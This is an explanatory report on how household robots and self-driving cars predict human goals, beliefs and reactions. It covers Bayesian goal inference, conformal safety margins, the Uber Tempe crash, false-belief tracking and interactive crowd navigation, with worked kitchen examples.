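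Suppose a step towards the stove takes the adult 0.5 m closer to it and 0.3 m further from the fridge, and a step towards the fridge does the reverse. Let *Q* be the distance gained towards her goal and β be 2 per metre. If she wants the stove, a step towards it has a score of exp(2 × 0.5) = 2.72, and a step towards the fridge has a score of exp(2 × −0.3) = 0.55. The probability that she steps towards the stove is therefore 2.72/(2.72 + 0.55) = 0.83, compared with 0.17 if she wants the fridge.

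If the robot starts with even odds, one step towards the stove raises the probability that she wants the stove to 0.83. A second step raises it to 0.83²/(0.83² + 0.17²) = 0.96.

The starting odds can matter as much as the steps. If onions are frying, the robot might start with a probability of 0.8 that the person is heading for the stove. One step towards the fridge would lower that to 0.45, compared with 0.17 if the robot had started from even odds.

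Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this by showing them animated figures moving through simple mazes. In three experiments, participants judged a figure's goal while it was moving, judged its goal afterwards, or predicted what it would do next. The results supported the idea that people infer goals in an approximately rational way, but they do not show that a robot using the same method would correctly infer a real person's goals in a cluttered kitchen.

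The researchers also considered goals that change. Suppose the adult takes two steps towards the stove and then one back towards the fridge. A model that assumes a fixed goal still gives the stove a probability of 0.83. If the model allows a one-in-ten chance that she changes her mind before each step, the probability falls to 0.54, so the robot can respond to her turn much sooner.

The models in these experiments assumed that the person could see everything relevant. If the robot has moved the adult's pan and she reaches for its old position, her action looks irrational unless the robot can also represent her mistaken belief about where the pan is.

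### When the person has another goal, or none

Goal inference can go badly wrong when the person's real goal is not on the robot's list. Suppose the adult is wandering around while talking on the phone, and each step is equally likely to go towards the stove or the fridge. Her first two steps have a 50% chance of going in the same direction, and if they do, the robot assigns a probability of 0.96 to a goal she does not have. If the distances stay the same, the robot has about a 75% chance of assigning at least 0.96 to one of the two goals after ten steps.

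This also leads to bad predictions of her movement. After she takes two steps towards the stove, the robot predicts only a 19% chance that she will step towards the fridge next. The true chance is 50%, so the robot might judge a path safe that puts it in her way. The robot makes this error because it has only two explanations for her behaviour, and Bayes' rule divides all the probability between them.

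*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem by treating β, usually taken as a measure of how rational a person is, as a measure of how well the robot's model is working. The robot tracks about ten possible values of β and uses Bayes' rule to update their probabilities after each movement the person makes. If the person keeps doing things to which the model assigned low probability, low values of β become more probable. The predictions then spread over a larger area, and the robot keeps further away.

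For example, suppose the robot expects the adult to go to the stove and allows only two values of β. It gives a 50% probability to β = 2, meaning the model is working, and 50% to β = 0, meaning the model cannot predict her at all. She then steps towards the fridge. This step had a probability of 0.17 if β is 2 and 0.5 if β is 0, so the probability of β = 2 falls to 0.17/(0.17 + 0.5), or about 25%. After another step towards the fridge, it falls to 10%. The robot still does not know what she is doing, but it now gives almost equal odds to both directions for her next step, so it has to leave room for both.

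Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone that had to cross the same space. They compared their method with one drone that always trusted its model of the person and another that hardly trusted it at all:

- When people walked straight to a goal that the drone knew about, all three drones did about equally well.
- When people walked around spilled coffee that the drone did not know about, the drone that updated its confidence generally kept further away from them than the others and also finished faster.
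- When people headed for a goal that was not on the drone's list, all three kept similar distances, but the updating drone was several seconds faster.

The recorded people could not react to the drone, and there was only one person at a time. The team also flew a real drone around a person as a demonstration.

Their system rejects any path on which the estimated probability of a collision exceeds 1%. A path it accepts can still have a total risk above 1%, because the software saves time by using the risk at the single most dangerous moment as its estimate for the whole path. If a path had three separate moments with a 0.9% risk each, the total risk could be as high as 2.7%, but the software would count it as 0.9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is optimistic, but argue that the drone makes up for this by planning again whenever it has new information.

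In a small kitchen, a robot with little confidence in its predictions may still find no acceptable path and have to wait.

### Setting a margin from past errors

Fisac's method needs a formula for how people choose their steps. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that works with any predictor, including a neural network whose workings nobody understands. It sets the safety margin according to the size of the predictor's past errors.

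Engineers first collect recordings of people walking that they did not use to train the predictor. For each walk, they note the largest distance between where the predictor placed the person and where she really was. They then sort these errors from smallest to largest. For a margin that holds with probability 1 − α, they choose the error at position *k*, where *n* is the number of recordings:

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

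With 99 recordings and a target of 95%, *k* is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.7 m, the robot draws a circle with a radius of 0.7 m around each predicted position and stays out of it. At least 95% of new walks should stay inside their circles. For a target of 99%, the radius would have to be the largest of the 99 errors. With fewer recordings, the method could not give a margin for that target.

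This adds a guarantee that holds even if the predictor's assumptions about human behaviour are wrong, provided the new walks come from the same conditions as the recordings. Recordings of adults in a laboratory are a poor guide to how a toddler moves in a kitchen, and people may walk differently once a robot is moving among them. Engineers can partly deal with such changes by widening the margin whenever a person leaves the circle.

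The guarantee is also an average over everyone. Suppose adults made 90% of the recorded walks and children made 10%. A margin that works for 99% of the adults' walks but only 59% of the children's still works for 95% overall. The people the robot predicts worst may also be the easiest for it to hurt, so a household robot would probably need a separate margin for children.

### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's software had predicted. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, while travelling at about 44 mph, but never identified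 her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What the software labelled her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
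| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but now partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software assigned goals according to these labels. For example, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Each time the label changed, the software also ignored her earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing the road.

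Even with the correct label, the software might not have predicted the crossing, because Uber had not given it an explicit goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could sometimes predict that such pedestrians would cross, if it had tracked them continuously as pedestrians. Leaving out the goal is similar to giving "crossing the road here" a starting probability of zero, which no evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. Uber should have anticipated such crossings, because its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators had seen people cross away from crosswalks.

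A better but still simple model of pedestrians could have fixed this part of the failure. If the software had kept the woman's earlier positions and extended her path in a straight line, it would probably have predicted the collision several seconds ahead. A car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 m to stop within the software's braking limits, and this one was still 74 m from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash.

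After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. The simulation used a newer version of the whole system, so it does not show how much each change contributed.

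A more elaborate model could even have made the prediction worse. A model built on the assumption that pedestrians protect themselves might have predicted that she would wait for the car to pass. The NTSB could not determine whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake. She had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which may have affected her perception and judgement.

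Other parts of the failure had nothing to do with predicting pedestrians. When the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms. After that second, it still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it not to if a crash was unavoidable. It sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

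Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Volvo, the car's maker, simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with that system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but it supports Barez's case for safeguards that do not rely on the main AI system.

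The NTSB gave the human operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. Uber's safety plan relied on a prediction about her too, that she would watch the road and take over in time. It was a poor prediction because people who supervise a mostly reliable machine tend to stop paying attention. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera system that chimed if the driver looked away for several seconds.

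## Tracking what a person has seen and believes

A robot that infers only the adult's goal cannot predict that she will reach for her pan in its old place after the robot has moved it. She has a false belief about where the pan is, so the robot has to track what she has seen as well as what she is trying to do.

### The false-belief task

Psychologists test this ability with the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In their story, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard, and while he is out, his mother moves it to another. Children who hear the story have to say where Maxi will look when he comes back. *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou et al., 2025) describes the best-known later version, in which Sally puts a ball in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child passes by saying that Sally will look in the basket.

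The test works only because Sally is wrong about where the ball is. If nobody had moved it, a child could give the right answer by naming the ball's real location, without considering Sally's mind at all. The task therefore measures whether someone can keep what they know separate from what another person knows, and base a prediction on the other person's information.

This is a narrow part of theory of mind. The storyteller makes it obvious what Sally has and hasn't seen, and the child only has to answer a question. A robot in a kitchen has to work out for itself what the adult noticed and decide whether to act on it.

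### Keeping a record for each person

A robot can do this by keeping one record of the kitchen as it is, and another for each person of the kitchen as that person last saw it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The robot records the location and state of each object from its own sensors.
2. It estimates what each person can see from where they are standing, which way they are facing and what blocks their view.
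3. When something changes, it updates a person's record only if they probably noticed the change or heard about it.
4. It compares the records and speaks or acts if a difference could cause trouble.

If the robot boiled the kettle and moved two things while the adult's back was turned, the records might look like this:

| Object | Robot's record | Adult's record | What could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
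| Kettle | Hot | Cold | She touches it |
| Pan | Back of the stove | Front of the stove | She reaches for the handle and grabs hot metal |
| Teaspoons | Left drawer | Right drawer | She wastes a few seconds |
| Biscuits | Beside the kettle | Beside the kettle | Nothing |

*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MindClaw, a system that keeps separate records like these. Its table stores only object locations, so it would not show a difference if a kettle boiled without moving. A version meant to prevent burns would also need to record temperature.

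Estimating what a person has noticed is probably the hardest step. *Explicit Modelling of Theory of Mind for Belief Prediction* (2024) describes a system that predicts two people's beliefs from their gaze, their body language, video of the scene and the locations of objects. It uses a separate neural network for each person, and the researchers report that modelling beliefs explicitly helped it predict false ones. But gaze doesn't reliably show what a person has noticed, because the adult can look at the kettle without noticing the steam, or hear it boil without looking.

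Angelopoulos and colleagues handle this uncertainty with Bayes' rule, the same rule that robots use to infer goals. In simplified form, their robot estimates a person's new belief like this:

new belief in a state ∝ P(what she observed | state) × old belief in that state

The old belief includes any allowance she makes for changes she hasn't seen. Suppose the adult last saw the kettle cold and thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody has boiled it since. If a hot kettle gives off visible steam 80% of the time, and she would see steam near a cold one only 2% of the time, then seeing steam should raise her belief that the kettle is hot to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.018), or 82%. But if steam from the onions next to it raises that 2% to 40%, her belief should rise only to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.36), or 18%. The robot should not assume she knows the kettle is hot just because she saw steam.

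The same caution applies when a robot tells people something. In one of Angelopoulos's demonstrations, a user ignored the robot's explanation that somebody had swapped two toys. The robot's model continued to attribute a false belief to her until she could see the robot holding the wrong toy.

### A hot kettle that the adult thinks is cold

Suppose the robot has boiled the kettle, put it down and stopped moving. It estimates a probability of 0.7 that the adult still thinks the kettle is cold. If she does, there is a 0.5 chance that she will touch it, perhaps to push it out of her way. If she knows that it is hot, the chance is only 0.05, because she might still brush against it by accident. The overall risk is:

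0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.365

She has more than a one in three chance of touching a hot kettle even though the robot is standing still and within every limit on distance, speed and force. If the robot could correct her belief with certainty, the risk would fall to one in 20.

The robot could instead wait for evidence of what she believes. If she reaches for the kettle with a bare hand, the probability that she thinks it is cold rises to 0.35/0.365, or 96%. By then, the robot may have less than a second to warn her. It could also follow a rule to shout whenever a hand approaches something hot, which requires no estimate of anyone's beliefs but leaves her just as little time.

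### Always announcing the change

A simpler policy is to announce "the kettle is hot" every time it boils, whether or not the adult already knows. If she takes in the announcement 90% of the time, the chance that she still thinks the kettle is cold falls from 0.7 to 0.07, and the risk of her touching it falls to about 0.08. A robot that tracked her beliefs would also have spoken up in this case. It would act differently only when she already knew the kettle was hot, by staying quiet.

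That silence may be valuable if people stop listening to a robot that talks all the time. The table compares four policies using made-up figures for how often the adult takes notice.

| Policy | Share of false beliefs corrected | Risk of touching the kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0% | 0.365 |
| Always announce, and she takes notice 90% of the time | 90% | 0.08 |
| Always announce, and she takes notice 50% of the time | 50% | 0.21 |
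| Speak only after detecting a false belief, which works 90% of the time, and she takes notice 90% of the time | 81% | 0.11 |

Speaking selectively is safer than always announcing only if the robot detects false beliefs reliably and constant announcements would make the person noticeably less attentive. If she took notice of more than 81% of constant announcements, always announcing would be safer.

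How bad the mistake would be also matters. Correcting the adult's false belief lowers her chance of touching the kettle by 0.45. Suppose she would put up with 1,000 needless announcements to avoid one burn, and that announcements get through 90% of the time. The robot should then speak whenever the chance that she is unaware exceeds 1/(1,000 × 0.45 × 0.9), or about 0.25%. A robot can rarely be 99.75% sure that somebody knows a kettle is hot, so it might as well announce every hot kettle. Looking for teaspoons in the wrong drawer is barely worse than being interrupted, so the robot should mention that they have moved only if it is fairly sure that she is about to look in the wrong place.

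The best policy is therefore probably to always announce a few serious hazards and to use belief tracking for the many small changes, since announcing all of those would make the robot a nuisance. Belief tracking may also help when the robot has changed nothing. *Can You Handle The Truth?* (Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone baking a cake who reaches for salt, thinking it is sugar, because a flatmate has put the container in the wrong place. A robot that announced only its own actions would not warn the baker.

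A robot can sometimes prevent the false belief. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2023) point out that a robot can create a false belief by acting while a person is absent, and they extended a planning program to anticipate this. In the kitchen, the robot could wait until the adult is looking before it moves the pan, or put the pan back before she turns round. A kettle with a cool outer wall would be safer whatever she believes. Neither tracking beliefs nor making announcements would do much to protect the small child, who may not understand what "hot" means, so the robot still has to keep the kettle out of the child's reach.

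### Do people believe the robot?

A correction prevents a burn only if the person believes it. Angelopoulos and colleagues studied how people respond to such corrections in an online experiment with 110 participants, who directed a simulated robot as it tidied away a ball and a teddy bear. Participants first saw where the toys were. Fog then covered the scene, the toys swapped places, and each participant chose which toy the robot should collect first. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four robots:

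- One took account of both the participant's belief and her wishes. It told her about the swap and asked whether to pick up this toy or go to the other one.
- One took account of her belief only. It told her about the swap and picked up the toy in front of it.
- One took account of her wishes only. It went where she had told it to and announced that it was picking up the object she had suggested, although it was the wrong toy.
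- One ignored both. It went to the other location and announced only that it was picking up the object.

Participants found the two robots that mentioned the swap easier to understand and predict than the two that did not. Asking about the participant's wishes as well made no significant difference to these ratings. The robot that considered only beliefs received the highest trust ratings, but they were significantly higher only than those for the robot that ignored both beliefs and wishes.

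These results support telling people about changes, but they are weak evidence on whether a robot needs to track beliefs to do so. Because the toys had swapped places, a robot that announced every change could have given everyone the same message. To show the benefit of tracking, the study would have needed some participants who already knew about the swap, to test whether an unnecessary announcement annoyed them.

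Hellou and colleagues found that people often reject a correction from a physical robot. They tested 98 people in person with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Each participant watched an experimenter put three coloured balls into boxes, then left the room while the experimenter swapped two of the balls. The participant then returned and asked the robot to find the balls in a certain order. For 48 participants, the robot went along with their mistaken belief about where the balls were. It tried to correct the other 50, and only 8 of them accepted the correction.

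The robot that corrected people also earned no more trust than the one that went along with their mistakes, and participants did not rate it as warmer or more competent. Some said the correction made them "surprised and suspicious", and others trusted the experimenter more than the robot. Several wanted a fuller explanation, and Hellou and colleagues suggest that the robot could say it saw the experimenter swap the balls while the participant was filling in the questionnaire.

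If the adult in the kitchen accepted only 16% of warnings, announcing that the kettle was hot would lower the risk only from 0.365 to 0.31. She would probably accept more. Unlike the participants, who could not look inside the boxes, she can check for steam, and she loses almost nothing by treating a cold kettle as hot. Still, the experiment shows that a robot cannot assume it has corrected a belief just by saying something true.

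People also have good reason to doubt a robot, because its record may be wrong. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a robot arm on a wheelchair. The user can ask, for example, why the arm can't pick up a purple mug. A language model compares the question with the robot's lists of known objects, objects currently in view, and actions it can or cannot carry out. It then explains the mismatch, which may be that the robot has not detected a purple mug. If the user replies that the robot is wrong, the robot can correct its record or look again from a better position.

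This approach does not require a complete record of the user's beliefs, but it works only if the user realises that something is wrong and asks. The adult who thinks the kettle is cold has no reason to ask. Comparing records would not help either if the robot had failed to detect that the kettle had boiled, because the two records would match. If the robot had recorded the kettle as hot and she said it was cold, checking the temperature would be safer than taking her word for it.

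### What the person thinks the robot knows

People also have beliefs about what the robot knows. Suppose the adult has noticed that the kettle's lid is loose and assumes the robot has noticed too, so she says nothing and the robot pours. To anticipate this, the robot would need a second-order belief, which here is a belief about what she believes it knows.

*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) tested whether modelling such beliefs helps people teach a computer program. Participants taught an on-screen learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. For example, red cards might go in one bin, blue cards in the other, and green cards in either. Participants placed one card at a time, and the learner commented after each.

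People teaching a rule often keep showing examples that fit it and forget to exclude the alternatives. After showing many red and blue cards, a teacher may think the learner has understood that colour matters, although the cards might also fit a rule about shape. The second-order learner kept an estimate of what the teacher thought it knew. When that estimate seemed to differ from what it really knew, it told her what she seemed to be teaching and which alternative was still possible.

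Callaghan and colleagues compared the second-order model with two learners that did not model the teacher's beliefs. To make the comparison fair, they let these learners make two statements at once as well. One did so when the second-order model would have, and the other at random moments. All participants taught all three learners, and the researchers analysed data from 30 people.

After two-statement comments, people chose significantly more informative cards for the second-order learner than for either of the others. They also rated its comments more useful, with an average of 3.62 compared with 3.14 for each of the others. But they did not finish significantly faster or feel more confident about what the learner knew, and many could not tell the learners apart.

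The experiment suggests that a machine can get better information from people by telling them what it does not know. For the loose lid, the robot might do as well with a simpler policy of always saying, before it pours, that it has not checked the lid. Second-order modelling would be more useful when the robot is unsure about so many things that it cannot list them all. The method would also have to use much less computation, because the number of possible beliefs about beliefs grows very quickly. Callaghan and colleagues modelled only two human biases in a simple card game.

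### Can language models supply this ability?

A language model that could already reason about beliefs would save engineers from building much of this by hand. In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski argued that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in large language models, because they could solve false-belief stories. Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, replied the same year that small changes to the stories made a model fail. For example, when the container in a story was transparent, the person could see what was inside, but the model still answered as if she had a false belief.

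In 2024, Strachan and colleagues gave language models and people a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs but had more trouble recognising tactless remarks. In robotics, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) examined how robust language models' judgements were. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reports that this study found the models could be useful tools but were not reliable at theory of mind.

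These results concern older models, and newer ones may handle the altered stories correctly. Even so, passing written tests would not show that they can track beliefs in a real room. *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the common criticism that the tests use artificial, unchanging scenes that the model reads about as an outside observer. At a January 2026 workshop described in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), the psychologist Geoff Bird urged researchers to abandon inadequate tests. The organisers also held a competition for problems that need theory of mind and go beyond the Sally and Anne task.

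Zhang and colleagues' MindHelper test comes closer to a robot's situation. In a simulated home, a robot watches people continuously and has to decide when to help. In one example, David has a false belief about where an apple is. The robot should stay silent until that belief stops him from finding the apple, then fetch it from the fridge. In other episodes, the robot must work out an unstated goal, and some involve children or wheelchair users.

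The researchers measured how often each system stepped in at the right time when somebody needed help, and how often it stayed silent when nobody did. They also watched the resulting videos to check whether the robot had completed the task.

| System | Stepped in at the right time | Correctly stayed silent | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.59% | 99.51% | 3.80% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.05% | 94.27% | 0.00% |
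| OneThinker | 0.00% | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| MindClaw | 35.71% | 99.90% | 14.36% |

Most of the VLMs did nothing. OneThinker stayed silent in every episode, which gave it a perfect score for silence and an average of 50% across the two timing measures. Gemini 3.1 Pro never intervened at the right time either.

MindClaw did better by combining AI models with its belief table and rules for when to update the table, reason about somebody's beliefs, act, or do nothing. Without the table, it completed no tasks. Without the rules, it completed 3.06% of tasks and did nothing in 60.55% of the cases where it should have recorded a person's belief. This suggests that much of the difficulty is noticing, as events unfold, that somebody's belief needs recording. A written false-belief story largely removes that difficulty by stating who saw what.

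A larger language model made little difference to this part of the system. With GPT-5.5, MindClaw chose the right internal step 89.71% of the time, compared with 88.76% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Both figures are inflated because the right step was often to do nothing. In the remaining cases, the scores were 64.14% and 60.54%.

The comparison gave MindClaw some advantage over the other VLMs, because the researchers had derived its rules from successful and failed attempts at the same kind of task, while the others had only instructions. Even so, MindClaw missed the right moment in almost two thirds of the episodes where somebody needed help. An engineer could not rely on any of these systems to warn the adult about the kettle.

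MindHelper's definition of the right moment is also unsuitable for safety, because it means waiting until a false belief gets in the person's way. For David, the result is only a short search for an apple. But the adult's false belief about the kettle does not get in her way until she burns herself, so the robot has to act before then, based on what her belief is likely to cause.

### What the experiments measured

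None of these experiments measured safety. Angelopoulos and colleagues collected ratings of a simulated robot, and Hellou and colleagues recorded ratings and whether people accepted a correction. Zhang and colleagues measured timing and task success in simulation, and Callaghan and colleagues measured how well people taught an on-screen program. Kosinski, Ullman and Strachan scored answers to test questions.

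The wider research has similar gaps. Bauer and colleagues reviewed eight studies of theory of mind in human-robot interaction, including the one by Angelopoulos. All eight included some evaluation by people, but none reported how many interactions succeeded or failed. None checked whether the robot's explanations matched the reasoning that produced its behaviour, and only two reported at least 100 participants.

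To test the kitchen case directly and safely, researchers could ask people to cook beside a robot that simulates boiling a kettle behind their backs, using a harmless replica that records every touch. They could compare a robot that says nothing, one that always announces a hot kettle and one that speaks only when it detects that someone wrongly believes the kettle is cold. The test would have to run for several weeks to show whether people stop listening to constant announcements.

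## People who react to the robot

Suppose the adult and the robot are both heading for the gap between the counter and the table. Her next move depends partly on the robot. She might stop to let it through, hurry to get there first, or step back in alarm. But most of the movement predictors described so far estimate where she would walk if the robot were not there.

### The freezing robot problem

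A robot that predicts people this way can become unable to move. Say the gap is 2 m wide and the robot knows the adult's position to within 0.2 m on either side. If that uncertainty grows by 0.4 m per second on each side, then two seconds from now she could be anywhere in a strip 2 m wide, which fills the gap. A robot that avoids everywhere she might be has no way through, so it stops or makes pointless detours. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

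Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, argue that neither prediction nor uncertainty has much to do with the problem. Suppose the gap is only 1.4 m wide, the adult is standing in the middle of it, and the robot knows exactly where she would stand for the next minute if it stayed away. She is 0.5 m across, which leaves 0.45 m on each side, and the robot needs 0.6 m. Even with a perfect forecast, the robot finds no route. But she would probably shift 0.25 m to one side when she saw it coming, which would give it 0.7 m to pass through. People get through crowds by making room for each other, and a forecast that ignores the robot's presence misses the room they would make for it.

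*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) lists growing uncertainty as one cause of freezing, but agrees that a robot could still freeze even if it predicted each person's movement perfectly.

Trautman and Krause instead predict everyone's path together, including the robot's. For one person, the calculation is:

P(robot's path, person's path) ∝ P(robot's path) × P(person's path) × ψ

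The first two terms on the right are how likely each path is by itself. The last, ψ, is a number between 0 and 1 that falls towards zero if the two paths come too close at the same moment. The robot finds the most probable pair of paths, takes the first step of its own path, and then plans again. With made-up figures, the narrow gap might look like this:

| Robot | Adult | Robot's path alone | Adult's path alone | ψ | Product |
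|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | Stays in the middle | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Drives on | Steps aside | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.216 |
| Waits | Stays in the middle | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.140 |
| Waits | Steps aside | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.060 |

The robot drives on because, in the most probable pair, she steps aside. If she doesn't, the robot has to detect this in time to stop.

### A robot in a university cafeteria

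Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this approach in a university cafeteria over about three months (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*). A robot wearing a sun hat crossed 6 m of floor through the lunchtime crowd 488 times. An operator walked nearby and stopped the robot whenever it was within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The researchers counted such a run as unsafe, so "unsafe" does not mean that the robot hit anyone.

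One planner predicted each person's movement separately, including where they were probably going. Two others predicted the movement of the robot and the people jointly, and one of these also allowed for several possible destinations.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate predictions | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Joint prediction | 89 | 28% | about 42% |
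| Joint prediction, several destinations | 108 | 19% | about 32% |

The last column is a rough correction for differences in crowd density between the planners' runs. The planner with separate predictions made 46% of its runs in the researchers' four highest density groups, compared with 27% and 19% for the joint planners. The adjusted figures estimate how each joint planner would have performed in the crowds that the separate planner faced, based on its results at each density. They are approximate because the joint planners made only two to nine runs in each of the densest groups. Still, the benefit of the best planner looks closer to a factor of two than to the factor of more than three that Trautman and colleagues report.

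They attribute the difference to how the robot moved. The planner with separate predictions found few safe paths through the crowd, so the robot tried to creep along the walls, where it could not steer precisely enough. With the joint planners, the robot drove into the crowd, and people made way.

The team also tested a much simpler planner that planned half a second ahead and drove only in a straight line, varying its speed up to 0.3 m/s. It had no unsafe runs, but above 0.55 people per square metre, or about 11 people in the 20 m² test area, it stopped moving forward. This robot could avoid people without a model of cooperation, but it needed one to cross a crowded room.

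Two people in a 10 m² kitchen is a density of only 0.2 people per square metre, so the simple planner might be good enough there most of the time. A robot using it would still get stuck behind one person in a narrow gap, though it could solve that by saying "excuse me".

### Choosing an action for its effect on the person

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, go further than predicting that people will make room. Their car chooses its action partly for the effect it will have on a human driver. In simplified notation, the method has two parts:

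person's response to *u* = the action *h* that maximises H(*u*, *h*)

robot's choice = the action *u* that maximises R(*u*, person's response to *u*)

Here *u* is a possible action by the robot and *h* is a possible action by the person. The reward functions H and R score the outcome for the person and the robot, respectively. For each action it considers, the robot works out the person's best response according to H, then scores the outcome using R. It learns H from human behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's rewards from their actions, much as Baker and colleagues' inverse planning infers their goals.

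Suppose the robot reaches the gap in the kitchen just before the adult does:

| Robot's action | Adult's best response | Score for adult | Score for robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the gap | Pauses | −1 | 0 |
| Waits | Walks through | 0 | −3 |

If the robot entered and she kept walking, they would collide, which scores −20 for her. Her best response is to pause, so the robot enters. A robot that treated her as a moving obstacle would wait, because it would assume that she keeps walking whatever it does. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) points out that self-driving cars that treat people this way may never merge onto a motorway, or may get stuck at a junction with stop signs on all four roads.

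Sadigh and colleagues designed a car that pulled in front of a driver to make her slow down, blocked two lanes to move her into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction so that she would go first. These manoeuvres came out of the car's calculations, and nobody had programmed them as signals. A user study suggested that people responded to them largely as intended.

### When the person does not yield

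The calculation above assumes that the adult sees the robot. Suppose the robot is carrying the hot kettle and a collision would score −1,000. It loses 3 points by waiting, so entering first is better only if the chance that she keeps walking is below 3/1,000, or 0.3%.

A reward model can badly underestimate that chance. Sadigh and colleagues use the same kind of formula as Baker and colleagues, with the probability of an action proportional to exp(H). With the scores above, the probability that she keeps walking into the robot would be exp(−20)/(exp(−20) + exp(−1)), or about 6 in a billion. This formula allows for people who sometimes pick the worse of two options they are aware of, but not for someone who is looking at her phone. If she fails to notice the robot one time in 20, entering loses an average of 50 points, far more than the 3 points lost by waiting.

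A robot can try to find out whether a person is paying attention. In Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues' *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), a car inches forward at a junction and uses the other driver's response to estimate their driving style or attentiveness. This worked significantly better than only watching the driver. The paper acknowledges that treating other cars as moving obstacles is "physically safe" and objects mainly that it makes a car defensive and hard to interpret.

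An attentive person may also yield because the robot has left her little choice. The planner in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) tailgates a slower driver until the driver changes lane, then overtakes. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a simulated car brakes in front of a faster driver to make him move over. Both manoeuvres shorten the gap that the cars would need if the driver reacted badly.

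*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) makes a car account for the inconvenience it causes. In the kitchen, the robot might subtract four points for every point the adult loses because of its action. Entering the gap would make her pause, so it would score −4 and the robot would wait. This helps only if the robot knows what inconveniences her, and the paper assumes that the car already has access to the driver's cost function.

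A physical safeguard can deal with the remaining danger more reliably. The robot may assume in its planning that the adult will pause, provided a separate safety filter makes it approach slowly enough to stop if she doesn't. A wrong prediction then causes a delay of a few seconds rather than a possible burn.

People can exploit a predictable robot too. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* assumes that the human only responds to the robot and does not try to influence it. One customer in the cafeteria noticed that the robot turned on the spot to look for a clear path, and he moved around with it to stay in its way. Trautman and colleagues called this the "robot dance". A child might well enjoy the same game with a robot carrying a kettle, which could be dangerous.

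### Movement that shows the robot's goal

The adult can respond sensibly only if she can tell what the robot is about to do. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that help. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out early.

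Moving predictably can conflict with showing early what the robot is reaching for. Suppose a kettle and a teapot are side by side and the robot reaches for the kettle. The direct path is predictable, but for the first half of the movement the arm could be going for either object. If the arm swings out to the kettle's side first, the path is longer and less expected, but a person watching can tell sooner which object it is going for.

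One way to score legibility is to take the probability that an observer assigns to the correct goal at each moment and average it, giving more weight to earlier moments:

legibility = Σ w(t) × P(goal | movement up to time t) / Σ w(t)

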